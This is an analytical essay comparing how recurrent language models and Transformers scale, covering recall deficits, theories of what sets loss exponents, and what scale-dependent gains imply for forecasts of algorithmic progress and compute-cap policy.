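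The scaling lines stay parallel only if the deficit shrinks as fast as the reducible loss. The results in *Zoology* allow a rough check. From about 150 million to 350 million parameters, the gap on recall tokens fell by 32% for RWKV and 21% for Hyena, while attention's reducible loss fell by 22%, assuming a floor of 1.7 nats. These results show no sign that the lines diverge, but two model sizes are weak evidence.

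In newer models, weaker recall hardly affects the average loss. Gated DeltaNet's deficit of 0.14 nats on 1.7% of the tokens adds 0.002 nats to its average. If loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.1, training a Transformer with about 4% less compute would raise its loss by the same amount. RWKV's deficit on the Pile adds 0.042 nats, which corresponds to about a factor of two in compute. A recall deficit could explain much of the disadvantage of older recurrent designs, but it is too small to bend the loss curves of recent ones at the context lengths in these studies.

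Retrieval itself follows a different pattern. The table compares three recurrent models with the Transformer at the two model sizes in *M²RNN*. A negative difference favors the recurrent model for loss and the Transformer for retrieval.

| Model | Loss on Wikipedia, 410 million | Loss on Wikipedia, 7 billion | Retrieval, 410 million | Retrieval, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | +0.10 | −0.01 | −19 points | −20 points |
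| M²RNN | −0.02 | −0.08 | −8 points | −8 points |
| Gated DeltaNet | −0.03 | −0.07 | −4 points | −3 points |

All three recurrent models came closer to the Transformer's loss as they grew, but their gaps in retrieval hardly changed. The true retrieval gaps may be larger, because the Transformer scored unusually low on one of the six tests. Without that test, Gated DeltaNet trails by 9 points at the smaller size and 8 at the larger. All the models also used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others.

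### If the context grows instead

A fixed-size state becomes more limiting as the context grows. The model can't predict which details will come up again, so it has to store many that it will never need. The example model's 3,600 pairs per layer are ample for 4,096 tokens, but they would cover only a small part of a 100,000-token text. Distance adds to the problem, as the results for Kimi Delta Attention show. Kaplan and colleagues' LSTMs, which stopped improving within the first hundred tokens, are an early example of the same weakness.

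*L²M* (2025) formalizes the requirement. The information that the earlier part of a text carries about the later part grows as a power of the text's length, and the state has to grow at least as fast as that information to capture all of it. An attention cache does so automatically, while a recurrent model needs a larger state for longer texts.

Enlarging a recurrent model's state eventually uses up the computation it saves over attention. According to *StateX* (2025), the computation needed to update and read a state is proportional to its size. If the state grew in proportion to the context, so would the computation per token, and the total would grow with the square of the context length, as it does for attention. A recurrent model would keep part of its advantage if a slower-growing state were enough. *StateX* limits the extra computation by using a small state for most of training, then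 enlarging it in some layers.

None of the scaling studies covered so far increases context length and model size together for a purely recurrent model and also measures recall. Beck and colleagues' xLSTM still had the lower loss at 16,384 tokens, but a failure to recall distant details would barely raise average loss.

### Equal loss, different abilities

Because held-out loss is an average over tokens, a tiny gain on common tokens can offset a large deficit on rare ones. Kimi Delta Attention is 0.12 nats worse than the Transformer on recall tokens, which make up 2% of the total. An improvement of 0.002 nats on the other 98% would offset that deficit. Its actual improvement is ten times as large, so its average loss is lower than the Transformer's.

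The two models can score about the same or very differently on questions about a document, depending on the task. In one set of tests by Lindqvist and Orvieto, the Transformer answered 44% of trivia questions correctly and Kimi Delta Attention 43%. On extracting a stated attribute from a document, the Transformer succeeded 53% of the time and Kimi Delta Attention 10%. The gap was wider for the larger GRU in *M²RNN*, which scored 5% on the same kind of extraction task, compared with 67% for the Transformer, even though the GRU's loss on Wikipedia articles was slightly lower.

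Jelassi and colleagues had already found this mismatch when they gave trained models a phone book and asked for one of the numbers in it. Pythia, a Transformer, did far better than Mamba models of similar size, although Mamba had lower perplexity on the Pile.

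## Is the exponent set by the data or by the architecture?

Recurrent models and Transformers are good at different things, yet the loss curves of modern recurrent models have almost the same slope as those of Transformers. One explanation is that the training text sets the slope, through how often each skill is needed to predict it. Another is that the slope comes from mechanisms that nearly all large language models share. A third is that an architecture can change the slope by making better or worse use of its layers. Each explanation must also account for the classic LSTM, which has an exponent of 0.067 on text, compared with 0.093 for a Transformer.

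### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that predicting text takes a large number of separate skills, such as recalling a fact or adding two numbers. A model has either learned a skill or not, each token depends on one skill, and models learn the most common skills first. The frequencies follow a power law. If skill 1 is the most common, a token needs skill k with probability

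p(k) = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ

where α is a positive number and the constant ζ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss by Δ nats on the tokens that need it. Once a model has learned the n most common skills, its reducible loss is Δ times the probability that a token needs one of the others:

L − E = Δ · [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …] ≈ Δ/(αζ) · n^(−α)

The last step replaces the sum with an integral, which gives a smooth power law even though the model learns each skill all at once.

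The number of skills depends on model size and data. If each skill takes up c parameters, a model with N parameters learns N/c skills, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α). If each skill takes T examples to learn, a model trained on D tokens learns every skill for which D · p(k) is at least T. The number of skills then grows as (D/T)^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−β), with β = α/(α+1). Combining the two by the usual rule, 1/a = 1/α + 1/β, gives a compute exponent of

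a = α/(α + 2)

The only parameter in this formula is α, which describes the text. The architecture may well affect c and T, but these change only the coefficients. A recurrent model should therefore have the same exponent as a Transformer if it can learn the same skills in the same order.

The predicted relation between α and β is roughly right for Transformers. Hoffmann and colleagues' α of 0.34 implies a β of 0.25, and they measured 0.28. For Merrill and colleagues' Transformers, the predicted β is 0.20 and the measured value is 0.21. The prediction is less accurate for their purely recurrent model, at 0.15 against a measured 0.23, although the uncertainty in α is large enough to cover the gap. All three predictions are too low, and *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

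Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each subtask is to determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contains an odd number of ones. When the subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4, the average loss fell roughly as predicted, while the loss on each subtask dropped abruptly. In the Pythia language models, which are Transformers, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes rather than just one, so most tokens probably depend on more than one skill.

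### Skills that an architecture can't express

Merrill and colleagues extended this model to explain why their hybrid has a lower coefficient than the Transformer but a statistically indistinguishable exponent. They assume that an architecture can't properly express a fraction ε of the skills, and that whether it can express a skill doesn't depend on how common the skill is. A model may still learn to approximate a skill it can't express, for example by memorizing frequent cases. The approximation may lower the loss by less (Δ′ instead of Δ), need more parameters, or need more examples (T′ instead of T).

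The law for data then becomes

L − E(ε) ∝ [(1 − ε) Δ T^β + ε Δ′ T′^β] · D^(−β)

The exponent β is unchanged because a random sample of the skills follows the same power law as the full list. The floor E(ε) rises if Δ′ is smaller than Δ. Merrill and colleagues say outright in an earlier version of the paper that the pretraining data control the exponents.

They think their measurements best fit the case in which inexpressible skills need more examples but are otherwise the same. The Transformer's data coefficient is 13% higher than the hybrid's. Suppose the hybrid can express every skill. To explain the gap, each skill the Transformer can't express would need about 10 times as many examples if one skill in five were inexpressible, or about 50 times as many if one in ten were. These numbers are not absurd, but no one has measured the share of inexpressible skills or how many more examples they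 need.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on the explanation. Gated DeltaNet can track changing variables only if its erasing term is doubled. Without the doubling, the hybrid's accuracy on the task that combines tracking with recall fell from nearly perfect to 57% at the longest length tested. But the doubling made little difference to language modeling. At 1 billion parameters, the hybrid's average score on mathematics, code and question answering was 0.669 bits per byte with the doubling and 0.667 without it (lower is better). For purely recurrent models, the scores were 0.677 and 0.674.

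So the extra expressive power probably does not cause the hybrid's lead. Merrill and colleagues mention more stable training as another possible cause. Alternatively, variable tracking may matter only for skills too rare to affect models of this size. Part of the theory could then still hold, but not its assumption that whether a model can express a skill is independent of how common the skill is.

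### What if the missing skills are rare?

The argument for a fixed exponent depends on the assumption of independence, which there are reasons to doubt. Skills that require tracking many changes or remembering a detail over thousands of tokens are plausibly rarer than those that depend on the last few words. If the skills a recurrent model lacks are concentrated among the rare ones, the effect on the exponent depends on whether the model can learn them with more resources.

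If a model can't learn some skills at all, its loss levels off. A model that can express only the first million skills would follow the Transformer's loss curve until it had learned most of them, then level off at a higher loss. Experiments too small to reach that point would show no difference between the architectures.

If a recurrent model can learn rare skills with a fixed multiple of the compute a Transformer needs, its slope changes only temporarily. Suppose that it needs ten times as many parameters and ten times as many examples as a Transformer for rare skills, but the same number of each for common ones. As the models grow and move on to rare skills, the recurrent model's compute multiplier rises from 1 toward 100. Once almost everything left to learn is rare, the two models' lines of loss against compute are parallel again.

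A lasting change in the exponent requires the extra cost to keep growing with rarity. If the parameters and examples needed for skill k both grow as k^γ relative to the Transformer's, the same derivation gives

a = α/(α + 2 + 2γ)

A Transformer exponent of 0.093 corresponds to α = 0.205, and lowering the exponent to the LSTM's 0.067 requires a γ of about 0.43. With that γ, each tenfold step down the list of skills would multiply the resources the LSTM needs to learn a skill by 2.7.

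The LSTM measurements can't distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one because they cover only about one order of magnitude of compute. According to this model, the number of skills learned would only double over that range.

Recall is the best-documented weakness of recurrent models, but it doesn't clearly fit any of these cases. Copying from earlier in the text is arguably a single common skill that these models perform imperfectly. If this caused an error of fixed size on a fixed share of tokens, it would raise the loss floor without changing the exponent. The exponent would change only if larger models learned to use increasingly distant or obscure repetitions that a recurrent model could not.

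*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) shows that the order of learning matters too. In the paper's idealized model, the target consists of independent components whose importance falls as a power of their rank, and a learner may skip an important component while learning lesser ones. If that power is −1.6, a learner that acquires the components in order has an exponent of 0.6. If the number of top-ranked components learned without a gap grows only as the fourth root of the total number learned, the exponent can be anything from 0.15 to 0.40. Architectures that can eventually learn the same things can therefore have different exponents on the same data. The result is so far only mathematical, though Wang proposes a test on real networks.

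### Exponents from generic mechanisms

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, dispute that the exponents come from power laws in the data. They argue that three mechanisms fix them:

- **Softmax.** The output layer uses this function to turn scores into probabilities. When the correct probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens, the training signal fades as the model approaches them, and the loss falls as training time to the power −1/3. Time here means the learning rate added up over all steps.
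- **Superposition.** A model represents more features than its vectors have entries, so the features overlap and interfere. The resulting loss is proportional to 1/m, where m is the model's width.
- **Layer averaging.** Most layers make similar small corrections, and their errors partly cancel. The resulting loss is proportional to 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers.

If the amount of data is proportional to training time, the data exponent is 1/3. A Transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so if width and depth grow in proportion, the parameter count N grows as m³ and the exponent for model size is also 1/3. The compute exponent is then 1/6, or about 0.167. The training text and the details of the architecture affect only the coefficients.

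The evidence for these values is mixed. Liu and Gore show that the three laws fit published losses from the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer model families. When they fitted the time exponent instead of fixing it, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four Pythia models. Hoffmann and colleagues' compute exponent of 0.154 is also close to 1/6. But most of the other Transformer compute exponents with a floor subtracted are between 0.09 and 0.12, and Merrill and colleagues' 95% intervals for the data exponent all end at or below 0.30. Liu and Gore expect their laws to hold only for large, well-trained models, and acknowledge that the statistics of language may govern early training. The theory may therefore not apply to the small LSTMs and Transformers in Gundlach and colleagues' comparison.

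Liu and Gore developed their theory for Transformers, so applying it to recurrent models takes some inference. Both kinds of model use softmax in the output layer and represent features in vectors of limited width. Recurrent models lack the softmax inside attention, which Liu and Gore mention as another place where the time law arises.

Items stored in a recurrent model's state also interfere with each other because they overlap, which the formula leaves out. By the earlier estimate, n items in a state of s numbers disturb a readout by about √(n/s). If the resulting loss is proportional to the square of that disturbance, it scales as n/s. With heads of constant size, s grows in proportion to width, so at a fixed context length this loss also falls as 1/m. By this rough calculation, a matrix state would change the coefficient but not the exponent.

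Layer averaging distinguishes modern recurrent models from the LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues trained. Mamba, xLSTM and Gated DeltaNet models stack many layers, each of which adds a correction to a running total, as in a Transformer. A one-layer LSTM has no other layers to average with, so its depth term would stay constant as it grew wider, in effect raising its floor. Subtracting the Transformer's floor would then make the LSTM's exponent look too small. Gundlach and colleagues' separate fit for the LSTM showed no sign of a higher floor, but that fit is weak evidence.

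### Recurrence in depth

A looped Transformer, such as the Universal Transformer of 2019, applies the same block of layers several times to each token. This recurrence is through the network's depth, whereas an LSTM or Mamba recurs along the text, so results for looped models are only weak evidence about whether those two scale like a Transformer. The results can still help show whether any change of architecture can alter the exponent.

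In early experiments, Kaplan and colleagues' looped models did slightly worse than ordinary Transformers at equal compute, and Tay and colleagues' Universal Transformer had a slightly shallower slope than the ordinary Transformer.

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about weight sharing. On text that the model sees only once, the best number of passes was between one and two at every budget. Two-pass looped models needed 6% to 8% more compute to reach the same loss as models of the same depth without shared weights, and this penalty did not grow. Looping helped more when the training data was 100 million tokens repeated ten times. With added passes, looped models then matched an ordinary model's best loss using 2.2 times less compute, probably because extra passes add depth without adding parameters that can memorize the text.

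### Changes of architecture that moved the exponent

Two other changes did improve the exponent in Chen and colleagues' experiments. One is a boundary operator, which rescales each token's vector between groups of layers and adds back the output of the first group. The other is growth, in which a model starts training with fewer layers and gains more partway through. The table shows how many times more compute a standard Transformer needs to match each variant's loss.

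| Variant | Multiplier at 10^18 FLOPs | Multiplier at 10^20 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| More layers at the same width | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator and more layers | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Boundary operator, more layers and growth | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The advantage grows with compute in every row except the first, which is a control. Chen and colleagues calculated the multipliers by interpolating between measured losses, so an error in the assumed loss floor can't explain the trend. The fitted exponent is 0.1113 for the standard Transformer and 0.1168 for the variant in the last row.

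They explain the trend by usable depth. In a standard Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total. This total grows with depth, so later layers change it proportionally less. Deeper models may therefore waste a larger share of their layers. If so, a remedy would help large models most, because compute-optimal models get deeper as budgets grow. The boundary operator's advantage stayed constant when they increased width but kept depth fixed, which supports this explanation.

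The effect is small and depends on careful tuning. Chen and colleagues tuned the training settings, the ratio of tokens to parameters and the learning-rate rule separately for each architecture. When they used the standard Transformer's settings for the model with the boundary operator, its loss rose by only 0.008 nats at one size, but its advantage in the exponent disappeared. The choice of optimizer also mattered, since the advantage of Muon, a recent optimizer, over the standard Adam shrank as models grew wider and deeper together. Part of the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's may come from their different optimizer settings.

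Chen and colleagues also trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with growth. It used 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, eight times the compute of the largest fitted run, and scored 0.3865 on CORE, an average over 22 tasks. GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version, from 2020, has an estimated score of 0.3852 and used 2.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, about 20 times as much. Architecture explains only a small part of that difference. By the fitted laws, a standard Transformer trained by the same team would need 1.8 times the grown model's compute to reach the same loss, and 2.5 to 3.5 times to reach the CORE scores of the GPT-3 models. The rest, at least a factor of five, must come from better data, a better optimizer and other changes since 2020. Chen and colleagues call the comparison with GPT-3 indicative and not controlled.

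This run doesn't confirm the difference in exponent either. Its loss was 0.03 nats lower than predicted. The multiplier was 1.6 at 10^20 FLOPs on the same text, and if the reducible loss is around 1 nat, an increase to 1.8 would change the loss by only about 0.013 nats, which is less than the prediction error. There was also no standard Transformer of that size to compare it with. The measurements up to 10^20 FLOPs are better evidence.

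These results appear to conflict with Liu and Gore's prediction that looped Transformers and similar variants would keep the same exponents as long as the underlying mechanisms stayed the same. They could reply that the boundary operator changes how layers combine, which is one of those mechanisms, but that would mean an architecture can change the exponent.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

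The table shows what each account implies for recurrent models. The last row extends Chen and colleagues' explanation to architectures they did not test.

| What fixes the exponent | Different text | Deep recurrent model compared with a Transformer | One-layer LSTM compared with a Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill frequencies | different exponent | same exponent, if missing skills are equally common | same exponent, on the same condition |
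| Generic mechanisms | same exponent | same exponent | higher floor |
| Usable depth | no prediction | same exponent, if it uses its layers equally well | lower exponent |

Changing the text while keeping the architecture fixed would separate the first two. Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, and found exponents of 0.1095 for the standard Transformer and 0.1146 for the grown one. The change of text lowered both exponents by about 2%, less than half the difference between the architectures. This is a weak test because both datasets are English web pages. Code and novels would probably differ more in the skills they require.

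The near-parallel lines of modern recurrent models and Transformers fit all three accounts. The LSTM results are more informative, because the one-layer LSTM's low exponent contradicts the simplest version of the skill model, in which missing skills are equally common at every rank. Lack of depth would explain the low exponent, and would also explain why the deep LSTMs that Danieli and colleagues trained kept up with Transformers.

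But two results count against depth as the whole explanation. Gundlach and colleagues' two-layer LSTMs had an even lower exponent than their one-layer LSTMs. In Droppo and Elibol's speech experiments, LSTMs that got deeper as they grew still had an exponent 15% below the Transformer's. Liu and Gore's theory can't explain the speech result either, because the speech models predicted sound levels directly, without a softmax.

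One experiment that could help settle the question would train two sets of LSTMs, one with fixed depth and one whose depth grows with model size. Both would use a modern Transformer design with LSTM layers in place of attention, and each would be tuned separately. If only the LSTMs with growing depth matched the Transformer's slope, usable depth would probably be the cause. If neither set matched it, researchers could group tokens by how rare the skill needed to predict them is. If the loss gap between the LSTMs and the Transformer widened mainly on tokens that require rare skills, that would suggest that the text and the architecture jointly set the exponent.

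## What does the comparison change in forecasts of gains from compute?

Forecasts of AI progress are usually based on two growth rates, one for the compute that developers use and one for how efficiently they use it. Multiplying the two is valid only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, so that the scaling lines are parallel. If Transformers have a larger exponent than the LSTMs they replaced, some of the gains that forecasters attribute to new algorithms come from developers' switch to Transformers years ago, which saves a larger proportion of compute as scale increases.

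### Effective compute

Suppose a new algorithm needs a third of the old one's operations to reach the same loss. Training with the new algorithm and C FLOPs is then worth 3C FLOPs with the old one, which forecasters call its effective compute. If G(t) is the efficiency reached by year t, relative to some starting year, the scaling law becomes

L = E + A · (G(t) C)^(−a) = E + A G(t)^(−a) · C^(−a)

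Efficiency only changes the coefficient, A G(t)^(−a). Better algorithms lower the line each year but leave its slope alone.

Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. With an exponent of 0.093, this growth alone lowers the reducible loss by 12% a year. If efficiency also grows 2.8-fold a year, effective compute grows 11.6-fold and the reducible loss falls by 20% a year.

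The two factors can't be separated if the compute multiplier depends on compute. In the fits for the LSTM and the modern Transformer, the LSTM needs a multiple of the Transformer's compute C that grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. A 4.1-fold increase in C therefore raises the multiplier by 73%, even in a year with no new inventions. A forecaster who assumes the two architectures' scaling lines are parallel would count that 73% as algorithmic progress.

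### The eight-month halving time

The best-known estimate of efficiency growth comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose size, amount of training data and loss on Wikipedia articles or Penn Treebank were known. They fitted a version of Hoffmann's law in which the size and data terms shrink exponentially with the year of publication. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

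Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, which takes about ten years at that rate. The interval becomes very wide when compounded over ten years, from a 380-fold gain with halving every 14 months to a 17 million-fold gain with halving every 5 months.

Ho and colleagues chose a version of the law that gives all architectures the same exponents. Because recurrent networks and Transformers might differ, they also tried three versions in which the exponents vary. These did slightly worse in cross-validation, explaining 88% to 91% of the variation in held-out results, compared with about 91% for the chosen version. The historical data therefore barely distinguish steady improvement from a change in the exponents, largely because newer models also tend to be larger, so time and compute rise together.

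Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since become more doubtful. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he accepts Parker Whitfill's objection that the method treats all developers as equally skilled at any given date. Correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. Ho still thinks efficiency improves several-fold a year. His best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, including gains from training after pretraining.

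### Two changes that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain by measuring or estimating the effect of individual changes. They extrapolated the results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan's allocation | 352-fold | 72% |
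| Kaplan's to Hoffmann's allocation | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The gains from the first two changes depend on scale and make up 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms. Most of the remaining 2.6-fold gain is attributed to mixture-of-experts layers, based on a twofold estimate from the literature.

At 10^16 FLOPs, the same accounting gives a total gain from algorithms of only about 20-fold. Under Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, hardware would have improved 32-fold in a decade. By these estimates, a developer with a small budget gained less from a decade of better algorithms than from a decade of better chips, while one who kept scaling up gained thousands-fold from algorithms.

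The total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, but it corresponds to halving about every 11 months, well within the interval that Ho and colleagues gave. The two studies differ on the cause, and therefore on what would have happened if compute had stopped growing.

### An LSTM with a 2023 budget

The largest entry in the table answers a counterfactual question: how much more compute would developers have needed in 2023 if they had never given up LSTMs? At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the fits give reducible losses of

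39.7 × (1.3 × 10^22)^(−0.067) ≈ 1.31 nats for the LSTM

86.2 × (1.3 × 10^22)^(−0.093) ≈ 0.76 nats for the modern Transformer

With a floor of 1.9, the total loss is 3.21 for the LSTM and 2.66 for the Transformer. The Transformer would reach the LSTM's loss with 3.6 × 10^19 FLOPs, or 365 times less compute. The LSTM would need 4.7 × 10^25 FLOPs, or 3,600 times more, to reach the Transformer's loss.

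The published total of 3,360 starts from the Transformer's budget, which gives the larger number. Repeating the calculation with the 2017-style Transformer gives a multiplier of 1,400, close to the 1,309 that Gundlach and colleagues report for the two scale-dependent changes combined. Starting from an LSTM with the same budget gives 230, which would reduce the total to about 600.

Extending the LSTM's line to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs means extrapolating by five orders of magnitude, and estimating how much compute an LSTM would need to match a 2023 Transformer means extrapolating by more than eight.

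Gundlach and colleagues vary the gap between the exponents by 25%. With the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOPs held fixed, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year over the whole period. With the coefficient held fixed instead, the total ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but this exaggerates the uncertainty because it also changes the losses within the measured range.

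The error may be larger than 25%, because the LSTMs had a single layer, and the deep LSTMs of Danieli and colleagues kept up with Transformers to 5.6 × 10^21 FLOPs. If the LSTM's disadvantage had stayed at the sevenfold gap measured at 10^16 FLOPs, the total gain would be only about 18-fold, and nearly all of the 22,000-fold estimate would need another explanation. The gain for developers at the time was probably between these cases, since they were already training LSTMs with more than one layer but didn't yet have the methods to train very deep ones in parallel.

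### The cost of Kaplan's allocation

The second scale-dependent change is in how compute is split between model size and training data, not in the architecture. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule makes large models too big for their training data. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for how much compute this wastes compared with the best allocation under Hoffmann's law, and the table gives values from that formula.

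| Compute under Kaplan's rule (FLOPs) | Times more than necessary |
|---|---|
| 10^17 | 1.5 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 |
| 10^24 | 18 |
| 10^26 | 130 |

The rule wastes almost no compute near 10^19 FLOPs, but above about 10^23 the waste grows roughly as the square root of compute. Researchers who tested the rule only near 10^19 FLOPs could therefore have accepted it, even though it would waste more than nine tenths of a 10^24-FLOP budget.

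This doesn't establish how much compute developers wasted, because it isn't clear which of them followed the rule. Ho and colleagues calculate a twofold to fourfold saving for the leading models of their time. Developers can make this correction only once, so those who already divide their budgets well gain nothing more from it as they scale up.

### Progress relative to which model?

Consider a developer who trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and never changes the design. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. Relative to a dense Transformer, which applies all its parameters to every token, the advantage stays at twofold, so the growth rate is zero. (The 63% lies between the 59% and 73% that the rounded fits give for the 2017-style and modern Transformers.)

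Both rates describe the same models. The danger is in combining a rate measured against one reference with a scaling law for another, as this example with the LSTM and the modern Transformer shows:

| Accounting | Growth of effective compute per year | Exponent | Fall in reducible loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Transformer compute | 4.1-fold | 0.093 | 12% |
| In LSTM compute | 7.1-fold | 0.067 | 12% |
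| Mixed | 7.1-fold | 0.093 | 17% |

In the second row, effective compute grows faster because the LSTM's disadvantage increases by 73% a year, but each unit of LSTM compute reduces loss by less. The two effects cancel exactly. The mixed forecast counts the Transformer's better slope twice, so its predicted reducible loss after ten years is 40% lower than in the consistent forecasts.

A long record of progress against an old baseline does not guarantee progress over today's models. A forecast should estimate how much new methods add to the model that developers would otherwise train.

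### If modern architectures share an exponent

Switching between modern architectures looks very different from the reconstructed switch away from LSTMs. In the Olmo Hybrid fits, a Transformer needs about 1.7 times as much compute as a hybrid to reach the same loss. If the fitted lines are parallel, with an exponent of 0.11, adopting the hybrid lowers the reducible loss once, by about 6%, and the loss then falls with compute at the same rate as before.

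When training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a factor of 1.7 equals about four and a half months of scaling. A forecaster should shift the whole curve earlier by that much without changing its slope. If only one of two developers with the same budgets switched architectures, they would stay four and a half months apart indefinitely.

Small differences in the exponent wouldn't change near-term forecasts much. The compute multiplier for the architectural changes that Chen and colleagues tested rose from 1.30 to 1.55 over two orders of magnitude of compute. If that trend continued, it would add about 5% a year to effective compute, compared with the 180% a year implied by an eight-month halving time. The purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet differs more from the Transformer, with a fitted exponent of 0.101 against 0.115. That gap would shift the multiplier by 19% a year if it were real, but the experiment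 couldn't distinguish it from zero.

Research is also cheaper when the lines are parallel, because a developer can measure a constant multiplier in a small training run and rely on it in a large one. An improvement that depends on scale may look useless until someone pays for a large test.

### How much comes from data?

Byrnes, a researcher who describes himself as a non-expert on training language models, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artifact of the method. He accepts Gundlach and colleagues' account of the Transformer and of Hoffmann's allocation. He estimates that all other improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 amount to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year.

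Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2's average score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, halving about every nine months. Byrnes suggests that 6-fold of this could come from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from tuning software to the hardware. Without the cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or a halving every 13 months. The total saving may therefore not be strong support for Ho and colleagues. However, the breakdown is a guess that fits the total, so it shows only that slow algorithmic progress is compatible with nanochat's low cost.

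One reader objected that Ho and colleagues' data include many models from after 2018, trained with different amounts of compute. With these models, the fit could in principle separate the effects of time and scale, and it would show no progress if algorithms hadn't improved. The same reader conceded that the results are very noisy because time and compute are correlated. Another reader listed 15 newer methods that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test. Gundlach replied that many of them, such as the Muon optimizer and reinforcement learning, came after the period the paper covers.

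More direct evidence that data matters comes from a September 2026 experiment that tested combinations of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOPs per training run. At that budget, the newest text reduced the compute needed for a given score on ten mostly multiple-choice benchmarks 12.0-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. The combined gain was about 15-fold, or 57% a year, much less than the product of the separate gains. All the recipes were for Transformers, so the 3.7-fold gain doesn't measure the effect of switching from recurrent models.

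These gains from data can't simply account for the difference between 3,360-fold and 22,000-fold, because Ho and colleagues measured loss on fixed test texts, while the experiment measured benchmark scores. Better training data lowers that loss only slightly. The gains from data may also shrink in larger models, which have room to learn from less carefully chosen text. But for a forecast of capabilities, a 12-fold gain from data outweighs any difference that studies have found between modern recurrent models and Transformers.

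### Compute caps

Some proposals to slow AI development would limit the size of training runs. The faster algorithms improve without more compute, the sooner such a limit stops being effective. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for example, recommends a limit of 10^24 FLOPs and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. It therefore also recommends restricting research on algorithms.

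Tillman (2026), in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, argues that a compute cap would work better than this suggests. In an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, the total efficiency gain was 21,400-fold with growing compute but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 FLOPs. At constant compute, efficiency therefore doubles every 13 months instead of every 7. After five years under the cap, a 10^24-FLOP run would match a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOPs with today's algorithms if efficiency tripled every year, but only a tenth of that if it doubled every 13 months. If Tillman is right, there is less reason to ban algorithmic research in addition to capping compute.

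Even the 13-month figure comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers, as Tillman points out, and developers can't make that switch again. The experiment with recipes and text gives a more relevant rate of 57% a year, which compounds to about tenfold in five years. But the experiment excludes synthetic data, proprietary data and reinforcement learning, which developers could keep improving under a cap.

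The argument has the opposite implication for policies that let compute grow while holding back algorithms. Tillman's example is AI 2040, a proposal under which training runs would grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOPs by 2035. If an improvement's multiplier grows with compute, larger runs would make the improvement more obvious, and even a poor implementation would beat the old method. The improvement would therefore become harder to conceal or avoid each year.

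Both inferences are weaker if modern architectures share an exponent, because researchers working under a cap could then find and use the same proportional savings as everyone else. But Tillman also cites evidence besides LSTMs. One study estimates that mixture-of-experts layers reduce the compute needed 7-fold at 10^22 FLOPs, and another estimates 20-fold at 10^20, with the saving growing with scale in both. These estimates differ too much to establish the size of the effect, but they suggest that Gundlach and colleagues' constant factor of two is too low for large models.

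### Acceleration driven by software

The same question bears on whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement without more hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, argues that they could. If efficiency more than doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, each round of improvement makes the next one faster, but if it less than doubles, progress slows. Published estimates fall on both sides of this threshold.

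These estimates credit research effort with gains that may have come from larger training runs. Correcting for this would lower the return on research and make an acceleration less likely. Josephson supports this view in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reporting that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Ho adds that efficiency may be growing faster than the threefold a year the estimates assume, which would call for a correction in the opposite direction. On balance, he considers an acceleration less likely than he did before, but still possible.

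Tillman sees a second reason scale dependence could raise the odds. If different algorithms become worthwhile at each range of compute, past experience at smaller scales is a poor guide to what researchers would find at 10^32 FLOPs. An acceleration that began there could draw on improvements that nobody can detect today. This is a reason for greater uncertainty, but no measurements comparable to those for past architectures support it.

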